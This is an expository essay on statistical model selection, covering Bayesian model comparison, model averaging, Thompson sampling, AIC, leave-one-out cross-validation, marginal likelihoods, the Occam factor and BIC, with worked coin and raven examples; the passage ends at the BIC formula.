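# Model selection as inference over models: how a bounded agent chooses a world-model for its observations

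## The problem: many models fit the same observations

Model selection is the task of deciding which of several rules to use for explaining a set of observations and predicting new ones. Scientists face it when they choose between theories, and so does any person or machine that learns from experience. A short sequence of numbers is enough to show the difficulty. An agent (whoever or whatever does the observing and predicting) sees 1, 2, 4, 8 and has to say what comes next. Most people say 16, because the numbers double: the nth number is 2^(n−1). Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, set a less friendly rule beside it:

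−n^4/3 + 7n^3/2 − 73n^2/6 + 18n − 8

For n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 this polynomial also gives exactly 1, 2, 4 and 8. Its fifth number is 7.

Rules that fit the four numbers can predict any next number, not just 7 or 16. Take the doubling rule and add the term c(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), where c is any number. At each of the first four positions one of the factors is zero, so the new rule fits the four numbers as well as the doubling rule does. At the fifth position the extra term equals 24c, so the new rule predicts 16 + 24c. Setting c to 41, for example, gives a prediction of 1,000. Since c can be any number, infinitely many rules fit the record. A longer record does not help, because we can add another factor to the term for each new observation. More computing power does not help either. Gilboa and Samuelson's agents have unlimited powers of reasoning, and fit to the data still gives them no grounds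 for preferring 16 to 7.

If 16 is the better guess, the reason must be something other than fit. Bayesian probability theory suggests two possible reasons: the weight an agent gives each rule before seeing any numbers, and the way a flexible family of rules spreads its probability over many possible sequences.

### Observations, models and likelihood

An observation, or percept, is one item of data that the agent receives, and D is the whole record so far. A model is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given that record. The doubling rule is an extreme case, since it puts probability 1 on 16 and 0 on everything else. If the agent also acts, the model also takes the latest action as input. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines an environment this way, as a function from the history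 and the current action to probabilities for the next percept.

One model of a coin gives heads a probability of 0.8 on every toss. This probability is a parameter, a quantity that can change while the form of the rule stays the same. All the models of that form, one for each value between 0 and 1, make up a model class. Straight lines are another class, with slope and intercept as the parameters.

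The likelihood of a model with fixed parameters is the probability it gave to the observations that occurred. The agent calculates it by multiplying the probability of the first observation by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, heads, tails. The 0.8 model has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1024, and the fair-coin model has a likelihood of 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. A likelihood is not the probability that the model is true, since the doubling rule and the polynomial both have a likelihood of 1 but cannot both be true.

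### Bayes' rule for parameters and for model classes

Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into probabilities of models. The agent gives each candidate a prior, its weight before any observation, and multiplies that prior by the candidate's likelihood. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products, which gives posterior probabilities that sum to 1.

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, applies the rule at two levels. At the lower level the agent takes a model class M for granted and asks which values of its parameters, written θ, are plausible (the upright bar reads "given"):

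P(θ | D, M) = P(D | θ, M) × P(θ | M) / P(D | M)

At the upper level the agent asks which class is plausible:

P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

The term P(D | M) is the denominator in the lower-level formula, where it makes the parameter probabilities sum to 1, and the likelihood in the numerator of the upper-level formula. Murray and Ghahramani (2005) make the same connection in *A note on the evidence and Bayesian Occam's razor*, where the normalising constant for the parameters is the score of the class. This term is usually called the marginal likelihood, meaning the likelihood averaged over the parameter values with the prior as weights.

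The four coin tosses illustrate the two levels. Suppose one class contains only a fair coin, and the other contains two bent coins, one with a 0.8 chance of heads and one with a 0.2 chance, each with half of the prior weight inside the class. At the lower level, prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.1024 = 0.0512 for the heads-heavy coin and 0.5 × 0.0064 = 0.0032 for the tails-heavy coin. Dividing each by their total, 0.0544, gives posterior probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06.

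That total is also the bent class's marginal likelihood. The fair class contains only one coin, so its marginal likelihood is that coin's likelihood, 0.0625. With equal prior weight on the two classes, the upper level gives a posterior probability of 0.53 to the fair class and 0.47 to the bent class. A nearly even split seems about right after four tosses. The bent class comes out slightly behind, even though it contains the best-fitting coin of the three, because half of its prior weight was on a coin that fitted badly.

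### Selecting, averaging and sampling

The agent now has its probabilities and still has to predict the fifth toss. There are three things it can do.

The agent can select the more probable class, the fair coin, and ignore the other, which gives heads a probability of 0.5. It can average the two classes' predictions, weighting each by the class's posterior probability. The bent class predicts heads with probability 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the average, or mixture, is 0.53 × 0.5 + 0.47 × 0.76 = 0.62. Or it can sample one class at random, with a 0.53 chance of the fair coin and a 0.47 chance of the bent ones, and predict as if that class were the true one.

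The textbook answer is to average over the models. MacKay writes that comparing models does not imply choosing one, and that ideal Bayesian prediction sums over all of them. Data analysts mostly select one model anyway and proceed as though it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* that this leads to overconfident inferences and to decisions riskier than they look. In the coin example, selection discards a 47% chance that the coin is bent. Selection can also be unstable, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) note in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. If the fifth toss lands heads, the bent class becomes the more probable one, and the selecting agent's probability of heads jumps from 0.5 to 0.79, while the averaging agent's rises from 0.62 to 0.67. The advantage of selection is that the agent needs to keep and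 run only one model.

Sampling adds noise to model selection, and that noise can help an agent explore. In Thompson sampling, the method that Leike and colleagues study, the agent draws one model from the posterior and follows the best plan for that model. It keeps to the plan long enough to cover most of the future reward that counts, then draws again. Sometimes it draws an unlikely model and so tries something it would otherwise have left alone. An agent that simply maximises expected reward under the mixture may explore too little to discover that its prior was misleading. Leike and colleagues proved that, under Thompson sampling, the expected gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable from the same point shrinks to zero, assuming that the true environment is among the candidates.

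People may be samplers as well. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) discusses an experiment in which participants learned to sort items into two categories. The proportion of participants who put a new item in a given category matched the Bayesian average over all possible sorting rules almost perfectly, but individual participants' answers did not. Each of the more than 100 participants seemed to apply one rule or a few across seven test items, and each rule's frequency in the group was roughly proportional to its posterior probability.

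### Whether the true model is among the candidates

So far nothing has measured how far a model is from the truth. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let P be the true probabilities and Q the model's. For each outcome x, take the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x), then average these logarithms with the true probabilities as weights:

KL(P‖Q) = sum over x of P(x) × log2[P(x)/Q(x)]

Suppose a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads and the agent's model treats it as fair. The divergence is 0.8 × log2(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.5), or 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits per toss. On average, each toss adds this much to the true model's log-likelihood advantage over the fair-coin model. Over 100 tosses the expected advantage is about 28 bits, or a likelihood ratio of more than 200 million to one.

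The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. It is 0.322 bits when a fair coin is modelled as having a 0.8 chance of heads, but 0.278 bits when the roles are swapped, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite when the model gives probability 0 to something that can happen. The doubling rule does this if the numbers contain any noise.

Statisticians call the case where the true model is one of the candidates M-closed. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, shows that in this case, if the true model has some prior weight, the mixture's forecasts will, with probability 1, eventually agree with the true probabilities. Yao and colleagues distinguish two cases where the true model is not among the candidates. In the M-complete case, somebody has a fuller model that they believe, but works with the listed ones because they are easier to compute or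 explain. In the M-open case, nobody can write the true model down because they lack the time, expertise or computing power.

In both of these cases, Bayesian averaging eventually puts all its weight on the single candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth. Suppose the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7 and the only candidates are 0.5 and 0.8. Their divergences are 0.119 and 0.041 bits, so the agent becomes increasingly certain of 0.8, which is false. The agent can't detect this error from the posterior probabilities, because they sum to 1 over whatever candidates it started with. Still, 0.8 is a tolerable approximation of 0.7, so this coin is an exception to Gilboa and Samuelson's claim that learning is hopeless when the process lies outside the set the agent considers possible. In general, the harm from misspecification (the lack of any true candidate) depends on how close the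 nearest candidate is to the truth and what the agent uses it for.

### What a bounded agent cannot do

The agent in the coin example could compute every sum, but a bounded agent has limited time, memory and computation, and these limits stop the inference at different points.

The agent cannot list all the models. Vul and colleagues note that six variables allow more than 3 million possible causal structures, and that there are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. Many sets of models are infinite. In the extreme case, Solomonoff's universal mixture averages over every computable model. Without a list, the agent cannot compute P(D), the sum over all models in the denominator of the upper-level formula, so it has neither posterior probabilities nor a full average. It can still compare two models, because P(D) cancels when one posterior is divided by the other. The fair coin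 beats the bent class by 0.0625 to 0.0544 whatever other models there are. But the agent cannot tell whether these two together deserve most of its belief or almost none.

The agent must also come up with its own candidate models. MacKay remarks that Bayes' theorem does not tell you how to invent models, and people seem to go wrong when inventing them. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman point to evidence that people reason close to the Bayesian ideal when they are given the hypotheses, but depart from it systematically when they have to generate their own.

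Finding only the single most probable candidate, instead of averaging over all of them, can be just as hard. Thirty yes-or-no hypotheses already have more than a billion combinations, and Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, cite proofs that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Finding a combination whose probability is merely close to the maximum is NP-hard too. These results are about the general problem. Kwisthout and colleagues stress that special cases, such as networks whose variables are only sparsely connected, can be easy, so an agent that selects quickly is relying on its problem being one of the easy cases.

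Scoring each model class can also take too much computation. For the two bent coins, P(D | M) was a sum of two terms, but with continuous parameters it becomes an integral. Even a crude grid of ten values per parameter needs 10^20 evaluations for a class with twenty parameters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) attributes the intractability of exact Bayesian inference to high-dimensional sums and integrals like this one. According to *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (Llorente, Martino and colleagues, 2020), analysts can often evaluate only the numerator of the lower-level formula, likelihood times prior. This is enough to rank two parameter settings within a class, but not to rank two classes, because that requires the denominator, P(D | M), which is the likelihood in the upper-level formula.

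An agent hardly needs to remember past observations to score a model it has been running all along, because it can keep the likelihood so far and multiply it by the probability of each new observation. But to score a model it has only just thought of, Laskey points out, the agent must go back through the entire record, along with any side information the new model uses. Laskey doubts that a real agent could do this. For example, someone who tosses a coin a thousand times and writes down only the number of heads can compare any two fixed biases. If it then occurs to them that each toss might depend on the one before, they can't compute the new model's likelihood, because they didn't record the order of the tosses.

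## Scoring models by fit, and why fit alone cannot choose

A likelihood shrinks with almost every observation. Under the fair-coin model, any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the probability of a much longer sequence is too small for an ordinary computer to store. Statisticians therefore usually work with the logarithm. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so each observation adds to the log-likelihood the log of the probability that the model gave it. This added term is the logarithmic score of a single prediction. It is 0 if the model gave the outcome a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls.

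With natural logarithms (one unit is 1.44 bits), the coin model with a 0.8 chance of heads scores −0.22 for each head and −1.61 for a tail. After three heads, its total is 1.41 higher than the fair coin's. A tail on the fourth toss reduces that lead to 0.49, with totals of −2.28 for the biased coin and −2.77 for the fair coin.

Some other scores reward exaggeration. Suppose a coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, and a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome. A forecast of 0.8 averages 0.68 per toss, while a forecast of certain heads averages 0.8. Under the logarithmic score, the true probabilities always have the best expected score. For this coin, a forecast of 0.8 averages −0.50, a forecast of 0.9 averages −0.54, and a forecast of certain heads scores minus infinity at the first tail.

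All this assumes that the model's predictions came before the observations. Maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a model class, instead picks the parameter values that score best on observations already made. For heads, heads, heads, tails, it picks a 0.75 chance of heads, which scores −2.25. That score doesn't measure how well the model forecast the tosses, because the 0.75 was chosen after seeing them.

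This matters when the agent compares nested classes, where the larger class contains every model in the smaller one, as the class of all coins contains the fair coin. The smaller class's best model also belongs to the larger class, so the larger class's best score can never be lower. For coins, the two scores tie only if the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018), in *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, make the same point about regression, where extra predictors improve the fit even if they capture only noise in the sample. Norton (2012), in *Simplicity in Model Selection*, gives an everyday example. A bus arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. The hypothesis that it comes at roughly 12:00 fits well enough. The hypothesis that its arrivals cycle through those three times fits perfectly, though few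 passengers would rely on it. The cycle hypothesis overfits, meaning that it fits the noise along with the pattern.

### An agent that goes by fit alone

Gilboa and Samuelson worked out how badly an agent does if it chooses models by fit alone. In each period, their agent predicts whether the next observation will be 0 or 1. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and is judged by its long-run average. The process that produces the observations is deterministic and belongs to a countable, possibly infinite, list of candidate models. For any finite record of observations, the list contains a model that fits it perfectly. The set of all computer programs that always produce an answer meets these conditions.

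A deterministic model has a likelihood of 1 until its first wrong prediction and 0 from then on. Whatever the agent has observed, some of the unrefuted models predict 0 next and others predict 1. These models all have the same likelihood, so the agent needs another way to choose among them. Gilboa and Samuelson assume that it is as likely to pick a model predicting 0 as one predicting 1. It is then right half the time, whatever the true process is, so its long-run payoff is 1/2, the same as from tossing a coin. It may well pick the true model at some point, but in the next period that model is only one of many tied models, and the agent switches to another.

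The argument depends heavily on the tie-breaking assumption. Gilboa and Samuelson defend it by symmetry, since for every program that fits the record, another fits it equally well and predicts the opposite. They add that a weaker assumption might let the agent earn more than 1/2 on some processes, but only by earning less on others. An agent that consistently favoured some of the tied models would also be ranking models by something other than the data, although it was supposed to choose by fit alone.

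Suppose the agent does have such a ranking, fixed in advance, and always uses the highest-ranked model that the record has not refuted. Gilboa and Samuelson require only that each model have finitely many others ranked above or level with it. The long-run payoff then rises from 1/2 to 1. For example, suppose the ranking has no ties and the true model is in 1,000th place. Each wrong prediction refutes the model in use, and only 999 models rank above the true one, so the agent makes at most 999 mistakes, which have no effect on its long-run average payoff. If one of the 999 is never refuted, it does no harm, because its predictions always match what happens.

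The proof works whether the ranking puts shorter programs first or is a numbered list in arbitrary order. An agent that ranked the polynomial above the doubling rule for 1, 2, 4, 8 would also eventually stop making mistakes. So the theorem shows that an agent needs some ranking, but it gives no reason to prefer simple models. It also puts no limit on how late the mistakes come. If the true model is in billionth place, an agent with a finite life may never reach it, so for that agent the order of the ranking matters a great deal.

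The finiteness condition makes the agent keep a model that works and eventually try every model. Gilboa and Samuelson give an example of how each behavior can fail without it. Suppose all the models that predict an initial 0 tie for first in the ranking. If the first observation is 0, infinitely many of them will fit any later record, and the agent is back to picking among them at random. Now suppose the ranking has no ties but orders models like a dictionary in which 1 comes before 0, so that models predicting an early 1 come first. If the process produces only 0s, the true model ranks last. The agent predicts 1 in every period and is always wrong, so its payoff is 0, which is worse than tossing a coin.

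An agent without a ranking can partly make up for it by being stubborn, which means keeping its current model until the record refutes it. The agent then draws a new model at random from those not yet refuted. If the draws give every model a fixed positive weight, the agent will eventually draw the true model and keep it. With a weight of 0.01 on the true model, the chance of missing it in 500 draws is below 1%. Stubbornness does not help if the agent never draws the true model. In Gilboa and Samuelson's example, the process produces only 0s, but the agent always draws a model that predicts a single 1 still to come, half the time in the next period, and the agent's payoff is 1/2.

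A payoff of 1 on every process may also be more than any computer can achieve. If the candidates are all programs, no general method can tell which ones finish. Gilboa and Samuelson proved that for every computable way of choosing models, there is a process on which the agent earns at most 1/2. This process runs the agent's own calculation and then produces the opposite of its prediction. They find it hard to imagine the world behaving like this. If the true process always finishes within some fixed number of steps, a computable agent can earn 1 by penalizing programs for their running time when it ranks them.

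### Noise, and accepting less than the best fit

Noise makes the best fit an even worse guide. Suppose that for each observation, every model on the list gives one outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. In a typical record of 100 observations, the outcome that the true model favoured occurs about 90 times. But the list also contains a model that happened to favour the actual outcome all 100 times. If the true model misses ten times, this other model gives each of those ten outcomes 9 times the probability, so its likelihood for the whole record is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times higher.

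An agent that keeps only the best-fitting models will therefore eventually discard the true model and switch from one model that fits by chance to another. Ranking the remaining models does not prevent this, because the true model is no longer among them. If some of the highest-ranked models predict 0 next and others predict 1, the payoff can fall back to 1/2.

So the agent has to accept less than the best fit. Gilboa and Samuelson let it set a threshold, say the fit of a model that is right 89% of the time. The agent treats all models that fit at least that well as equals, then chooses among them by rank. The threshold has to be below 90%, or the true model will fail it. An agent that has this tolerance but no ranking earns only 1/2, since tolerance alone just adds more models to the tie.

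An agent that combines a tolerance with a ranking, using the highest-ranked model whose fit meets a threshold, can still predict badly. Suppose the outcome is 1 with probability 90% in every period, and the top of the ranking holds a group of models that switch between predicting 1 and 0. Any model in the group whose fit is below the threshold predicts 1 and its fit recovers, while the model the agent is using predicts 0. The agent is then right only 10% of the time, even though each model it uses has a good overall record. The agent can avoid this by considering how consistently a model has met the threshold, as well as whether it meets it now. If the agent checks this over every period after the first k, its payoff approaches 90%, the best possible, as the threshold rises towards 90% and k grows.

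The agent does not need to know the noise level in advance. It can work out which models it would have chosen under many different thresholds. If a threshold is too high, the choice never settles, and the agent can take that as a sign to lower it.

Gilboa and Samuelson get a similar result from a smoother rule, which scores a model by its average log-likelihood minus a small penalty for complexity. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the payoff approaches the best possible, but at exactly zero it drops to 1/2. The result doesn't determine how large the penalty should be when the record is finite.

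### Akaike's criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike derived a specific penalty for fitted parameters by asking how well a fitted class will predict new data. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, call the quantity he was estimating the predictive accuracy of the class. To calculate it, one finds the class's best-fitting model for one record, computes that model's log-likelihood on a second record from the same source, and averages over all such pairs of records. The agent has only one record, and the log-likelihood on that record is too high because the agent used the same data to choose the parameters. Akaike showed that the excess averages about 1 per fitted parameter.

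A simple case shows where the 1 comes from. Suppose n observations scatter normally around a true mean μ with a known variance of 1, and the agent estimates the mean by the sample average x̄. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of any candidate mean m is

−(n/2) × (m − x̄)²

The estimate x̄ therefore scores higher than the true mean μ on this record by (n/2)(x̄ − μ)². The squared gap between x̄ and μ averages 1/n, so this advantage averages 1/2. On a new record of the same size, the true mean has the best expected score, and the expected score of x̄ is lower by the same (n/2)(x̄ − μ)², which again averages 1/2. The old score of x̄ therefore overstates its new one by 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 on average. Under suitable conditions, each further parameter adds another 1.

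The Akaike information criterion (AIC) accordingly selects the class with the highest value of

log-likelihood of the best-fitting model − number of fitted parameters

Many authors multiply this by −2 and look for the lowest value, which gives the same ranking. According to Norton, the simple penalty requires a record large enough for the central limit theorem to apply and a true model that belongs to the class the agent is scoring. The second condition is a problem when the agent compares classes with no members in common, because at most one of them can contain the true model. Versions of the criterion with additional terms do not require this condition.

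In Norton's example of overfitting, the two options score almost equally under the criterion. A random sample of 100 people contains 57 women, and the agent compares the hypothesis that the population is 50% female with a class in which the proportion can take any value. The log-likelihood is 0.98 higher at the best-fitting proportion, 0.57, than at 0.5. The penalty for the free parameter is 1, so the 50% hypothesis wins by 0.02. With 58 women, the difference in log-likelihood would be 1.29, and the flexible class would win.

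If the population really is half female, a sample of 100 will be at least this lopsided, in one direction or the other, about 13% of the time. Larger samples do not help. The error rate settles at about 16%, because the undeserved lead averages 1/2 whatever the size of the record. (The Bayesian information criterion charges more per parameter as the record grows, so its error rate in a case like this falls to zero.)

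### Whether predictive accuracy justifies simplicity

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, used Akaike's result to argue that data can support a conclusion about what kind of curve to fit. Philosophers had traditionally held that data cannot settle this, so that prior probabilities, a preference for simplicity or a background theory must decide. The data and the penalty for extra parameters together give an estimate of how accurately each class of curves will predict. When a simpler class has the better estimate, the agent has a reason to use it that does not depend on taste or on a belief that the world is simple. Forster and Sober thought this also explained why scientists value unified theories that are not ad hoc.

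Norton accepts the mathematics but thinks Forster and Sober take it too far. The penalty for complexity follows from assumptions about noise and sampling, and simplicity comes in only when a reader interprets one term of the finished formula as a reward for it. Forster and Sober extend the lesson to the choice between Copernicus's astronomy and Ptolemy's, but Norton replies that the appeal to simplicity there does not essentially depend on noise in the measurements. His reply seems right, because Akaike's argument is about how much a fitted parameter gains from chance variation. Where chance variation is not the problem, the argument does not determine how much to penalize complexity. But Norton's reply does not undermine Forster and Sober's explanation for ordinary curve fitting, which is a large part of science.

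Forster and Sober also raised what they call the sub-family problem against their own view. Suppose an agent fits a cubic curve, which has four parameters, and then treats the best-fitting cubic as a model class of its own. This new class has no adjustable parameters, so its penalty is zero. Because it fits as well as the full cubic class, it scores better than any polynomial class of the same degree or lower that was defined without using the data.

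Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that trading fit against simplicity works only if the agent had a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each candidate. In their ten million simulated data sets, the score of a relabelled cubic overstated its accuracy by an average of 3.9991, so practically none of the four units saved by relabelling reflected real accuracy. They also fixed a single curve in advance and looked at the data sets where it happened to fall close to the best-fitting cubic. In those, its score overstated its accuracy by only 0.43 on average, and most of its advantage was real. They had chosen a curve close to the true one, which helps their case, but the contrast is still large. An agent can also go wrong without relabelling if it adds candidates it has no particular reason to consider, because one of them may fit well by luck.

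Part of Gilboa and Samuelson's finding applies here too. Akaike's criterion can be used to choose between lines and cubics from the data, but only because someone listed the classes and counted their parameters without first looking at the data.

### Cross-validation and the dispute over it

Cross-validation estimates fit to new data without counting parameters. In the leave-one-out version, the agent sets one observation aside, fits the model class to the rest, and scores its prediction of the one left out. It repeats this for every observation and adds up the scores. The Bayesian version averages predictions over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of using only the best-fitting values.

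Suppose an agent sees heads, heads, heads, tails and considers the class of all coins, with every bias equally likely beforehand. It leaves out each toss in turn and predicts it from the other three. When it leaves out a head, two heads and a tail remain, and the class gives heads a probability of 3/5. When it leaves out the tail, three heads remain, and the class gives tails a probability of 1/5. The product of the four probabilities is 0.6³ × 0.2 = 0.043, which is below the fair coin's 0.0625, although the best-fitting coin in the class reached 0.105 when fitted to all four tosses. If the agent had instead predicted each toss with the coin that best fit the other three, it would have given the missing tail a probability of 0, because the coin that best fits three heads always lands heads.

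For large records, leave-one-out becomes equivalent to Akaike's criterion and has the same weakness. Gronau and Wagenmakers show this with the law that all ravens are black. The rival class allows any proportion of black ravens, with all proportions equally likely beforehand. Suppose all n ravens are black. Each left-out raven has a probability of 1 under the law and n/(n + 1) under the rival class. The product of the rival's n probabilities approaches 1/e as n grows, so the law's score is never more than e, or about 2.72, times the rival's. If the two start with equal weight, the law's share never exceeds 0.731, however many black ravens are observed.

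The other two examples, a fair coin with an even split and a normal distribution with a mean of zero, also end at 0.731. The statistician Harold Jeffreys described evidence of this strength as not worth more than a bare comment. With some priors on the flexible class, further black ravens reduce the support for the law. Under one common prior, the law's weight falls from 0.67 after one raven towards 0.62 as more are observed.

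This happens because leave-one-out fits the flexible class to nearly the whole record before each prediction. With 1,000 ravens, it uses the other 999 to predict even the first one. The law has no parameters to fit, so it gains nothing from this. If the agent had instead predicted each raven from only the earlier ones, the flexible class would have given the observations probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. These multiply to 1/(n + 1), so after 1,000 ravens the law would lead by 1,001 to 1.

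Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2018), in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian Leave-one-out Cross-Validation for Model Selection"*, reply that Gronau and Wagenmakers tested the method on a problem it is not meant for. Cross-validation is designed for cases where none of the candidate models is true, which they think is almost always the case. They also object to turning leave-one-out scores directly into weights, because the scores are estimates. They recommend reporting the uncertainty and selecting neither model if there is no clear winner. They prefer to combine models by stacking, which gives the law all the weight in the raven example. They accept that cross-validation, because it doesn't assume that any model is true, is poor at detecting small differences and needs far more data to do so than a method that assumes one of its models is true.

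Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, maintained their objection and extended it to stacking, concluding that these methods do not suit the aims of mathematical psychology. The uncertainty estimates can also be unreliable when models make very similar predictions, models are misspecified or data sets are small (Vehtari, 2025, *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison*). Predictions are very similar when the model classes are nested and the simple model is true.

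Vehtari and colleagues' best point is that the disagreement may hardly matter in practice. As the record grows, the flexible class learns the value that the simple model assumed, and their predictions become almost the same. After 1,000 black ravens, the law gives the next raven a probability of 1 of being black, and the flexible class gives it 0.999. An agent that only predicts one raven ahead can use either. But their longer forecasts differ. The law gives a probability of 1 that the next 1,000 ravens will all be black, while the flexible class gives about 0.5. An agent that needs such forecasts, or wants to know whether the law is true, has a reason to want a score that distinguishes the two.

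## Averaging over parameters: how Bayesian comparison penalises flexible models

The marginal likelihood can separate a strict law from a flexible class even when their next predictions are almost the same. It is the probability that a model class gave to the whole record before any of it arrived. The probability that the parameters have the value θ and that the record is D is P(D | θ, M) × P(θ | M). Adding this up over all the values the parameters could have leaves the probability of D alone:

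P(D | M) = ∫ P(D | θ, M) P(θ | M) dθ

The agent compares two classes by dividing one of these prior-weighted averages by the other, which gives the Bayes factor. Multiplying the Bayes factor by the ratio of the classes' prior weights gives the ratio of their posterior probabilities. Kass and Raftery (1995) emphasise that the classes need not be nested.

### Twenty coin flips

Suppose an agent flips a coin 20 times and compares two classes of model. One contains only the fair coin, which gives every sequence of 20 flips a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. The other contains coins of every bias between 0 and 1, all equally likely beforehand.

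We can solve the integral for the second class without calculus. If we draw 21 random numbers between 0 and 1, we can use the first as the coin's bias and count each of the other 20 as heads if it is smaller than the first. Because all 21 numbers are drawn in the same way, the first is equally likely to have any rank among them, so every number of heads from 0 to 20 has a probability of 1/21. Sixteen heads and four tails can fall in 4,845 different orders, which are equally likely under this class, so one particular sequence with 16 heads has a probability of 1/(21 × 4,845), or 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. This is 10.3 times the sequence's probability under the fair coin.

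Both classes divide the probability of each count equally among its possible orders, so the agent can compare counts instead of sequences and get the same Bayes factor:

| Heads in 20 flips | Probability, fair coin | Probability, unknown bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.176 | 0.048 | 3.7 for fair |
| 11 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 3.4 for fair |
| 13 | 0.074 | 0.048 | 1.6 for fair |
| 14 | 0.037 | 0.048 | 1.3 for unknown bias |
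| 15 | 0.015 | 0.048 | 3.2 for unknown bias |
| 16 | 0.0046 | 0.048 | 10.3 for unknown bias |
| 17 | 0.0011 | 0.048 | 43.8 for unknown bias |

If the two classes start with equal weight, seeing 16 heads raises the probability of the unknown-bias class to 91%, and seeing 11 heads raises the probability of the fair coin to 77%.

The flexible class loses at 11 heads even though some of its coins fit slightly better than the fair one. Each class's probabilities for the possible results must sum to 1. Under the fair coin, 88% of the probability falls on results from 7 to 13 heads. Under the unknown-bias class, only a third does, because the rest is spread over results such as 2 heads or 19 heads. The fair coin therefore gives a middling result such as 11 heads more probability.

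Evidence can build up much faster for the unknown-bias class than for the fair coin. Twenty heads in a row would favour the unknown-bias class by about 50,000 to one, but no result of 20 flips can favour the fair coin by more than 3.7 to one. Even 2,000 flips with an even split would favour it by only about 36 to one. A single flip can also change the Bayes factor from 10.3 at 16 heads to 3.2 at 15 or 43.8 at 17. *The power of Bayesian evidence in astronomy* (2011) describes the ratio as a noisy statistic for this kind of reason, and advises against accepting or rejecting a model just because the ratio crosses a threshold.

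MacKay applies the same reasoning to the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, a puzzle like the one with 1, 2, 4, 8. One class of rules adds a fixed whole number each time. The other calculates each number from the previous one, x, as cx³ + dx² + e, where c, d and e are fractions. With c = −1/11, d = 9/11 and e = 23/11, the cubic rule fits all four numbers and then predicts −19.9. MacKay lets the starting number and the added number each be anything from −50 to 50, which gives the first class a marginal likelihood of 1/101², or about 0.0001. With similar ranges for the numerators of the fractions and denominators from 1 to 50, the cubic class gets 2.5 × 10⁻¹². MacKay gives the two classes equal prior weight, so the simpler one ends up about forty million times more probable. The exact figure depends on the ranges, but a class with three adjustable fractions will spread its probability over a great many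 sequences for any reasonable choice of ranges.

A class's number of parameters is a poor guide to its marginal likelihood, which depends on how the class distributes its probability over possible observations. Murray and Ghahramani calculated marginal likelihoods for four classes on all 512 labellings of a three-by-three grid with two symbols. The class with no parameters gave each labelling a probability of 1/512. On labellings with an obvious pattern, such as crosses on one side and circles on the other, it had a lower marginal likelihood than the classes with one, two or three parameters, which concentrated their probability on such patterns. The fair coin does worse than the unknown-bias class on 20 heads for the same reason, since it gives all 2²⁰ sequences the same probability. *Bayesian Model Comparison*, a review for cosmologists, points out that a parameter with no effect on the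 observations incurs no penalty. For example, averaging over the year in which the mint struck the coin does not change the marginal likelihood.

### The Occam factor and the Bayesian information criterion

The best-fitting coin for 16 heads has a 0.8 chance of heads, and it gives the sequence 47.2 times the fair coin's probability. The Bayes factor is only 10.3, because the average also includes coins that fit badly. Dividing 10.3 by 47.2 gives 0.22, the Occam factor:

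marginal likelihood = best-fit likelihood × Occam factor

With 11 heads, the best-fitting bias makes the data only 1.11 times as probable as a fair coin does. Multiplying this by the Occam factor of 0.27 gives 0.30, so the data favour the fair coin by 3.4 to one.

MacKay interprets the Occam factor as the factor by which the range of plausible parameter values shrinks after observing the data. An Occam factor of 0.22 means that the class behaves like a set of about 4.6 distinguishable coins, only one of which remains plausible given the data. The Occam factor is small if the class needs very precise parameter values to fit the data, or if it allowed a very wide range of values to begin with.

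Laplace's method estimates the Occam factor without doing the integral. If the record is long enough, the likelihood is usually shaped like a bell curve near its peak, and the area under a bell curve is its height times its standard deviation times √(2π). For 16 heads in 20 flips, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or 0.089. This gives an Occam factor of 0.224 and a Bayes factor of 10.6, close to the exact 10.3.

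For a class with d parameters, the logarithm of the estimate is

log P(D | M) ≈ log P(D | θ̂, M) + log P(θ̂ | M) + (d/2) log 2π + ½ log det Σ

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting set of parameter values, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the bell curve, which contains its width in every direction. Each width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, so the last term is −(d/2) log n plus a part that hardly changes. Dropping everything that doesn't grow with n leaves the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

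log-likelihood of the best-fitting model − (d/2) × log n

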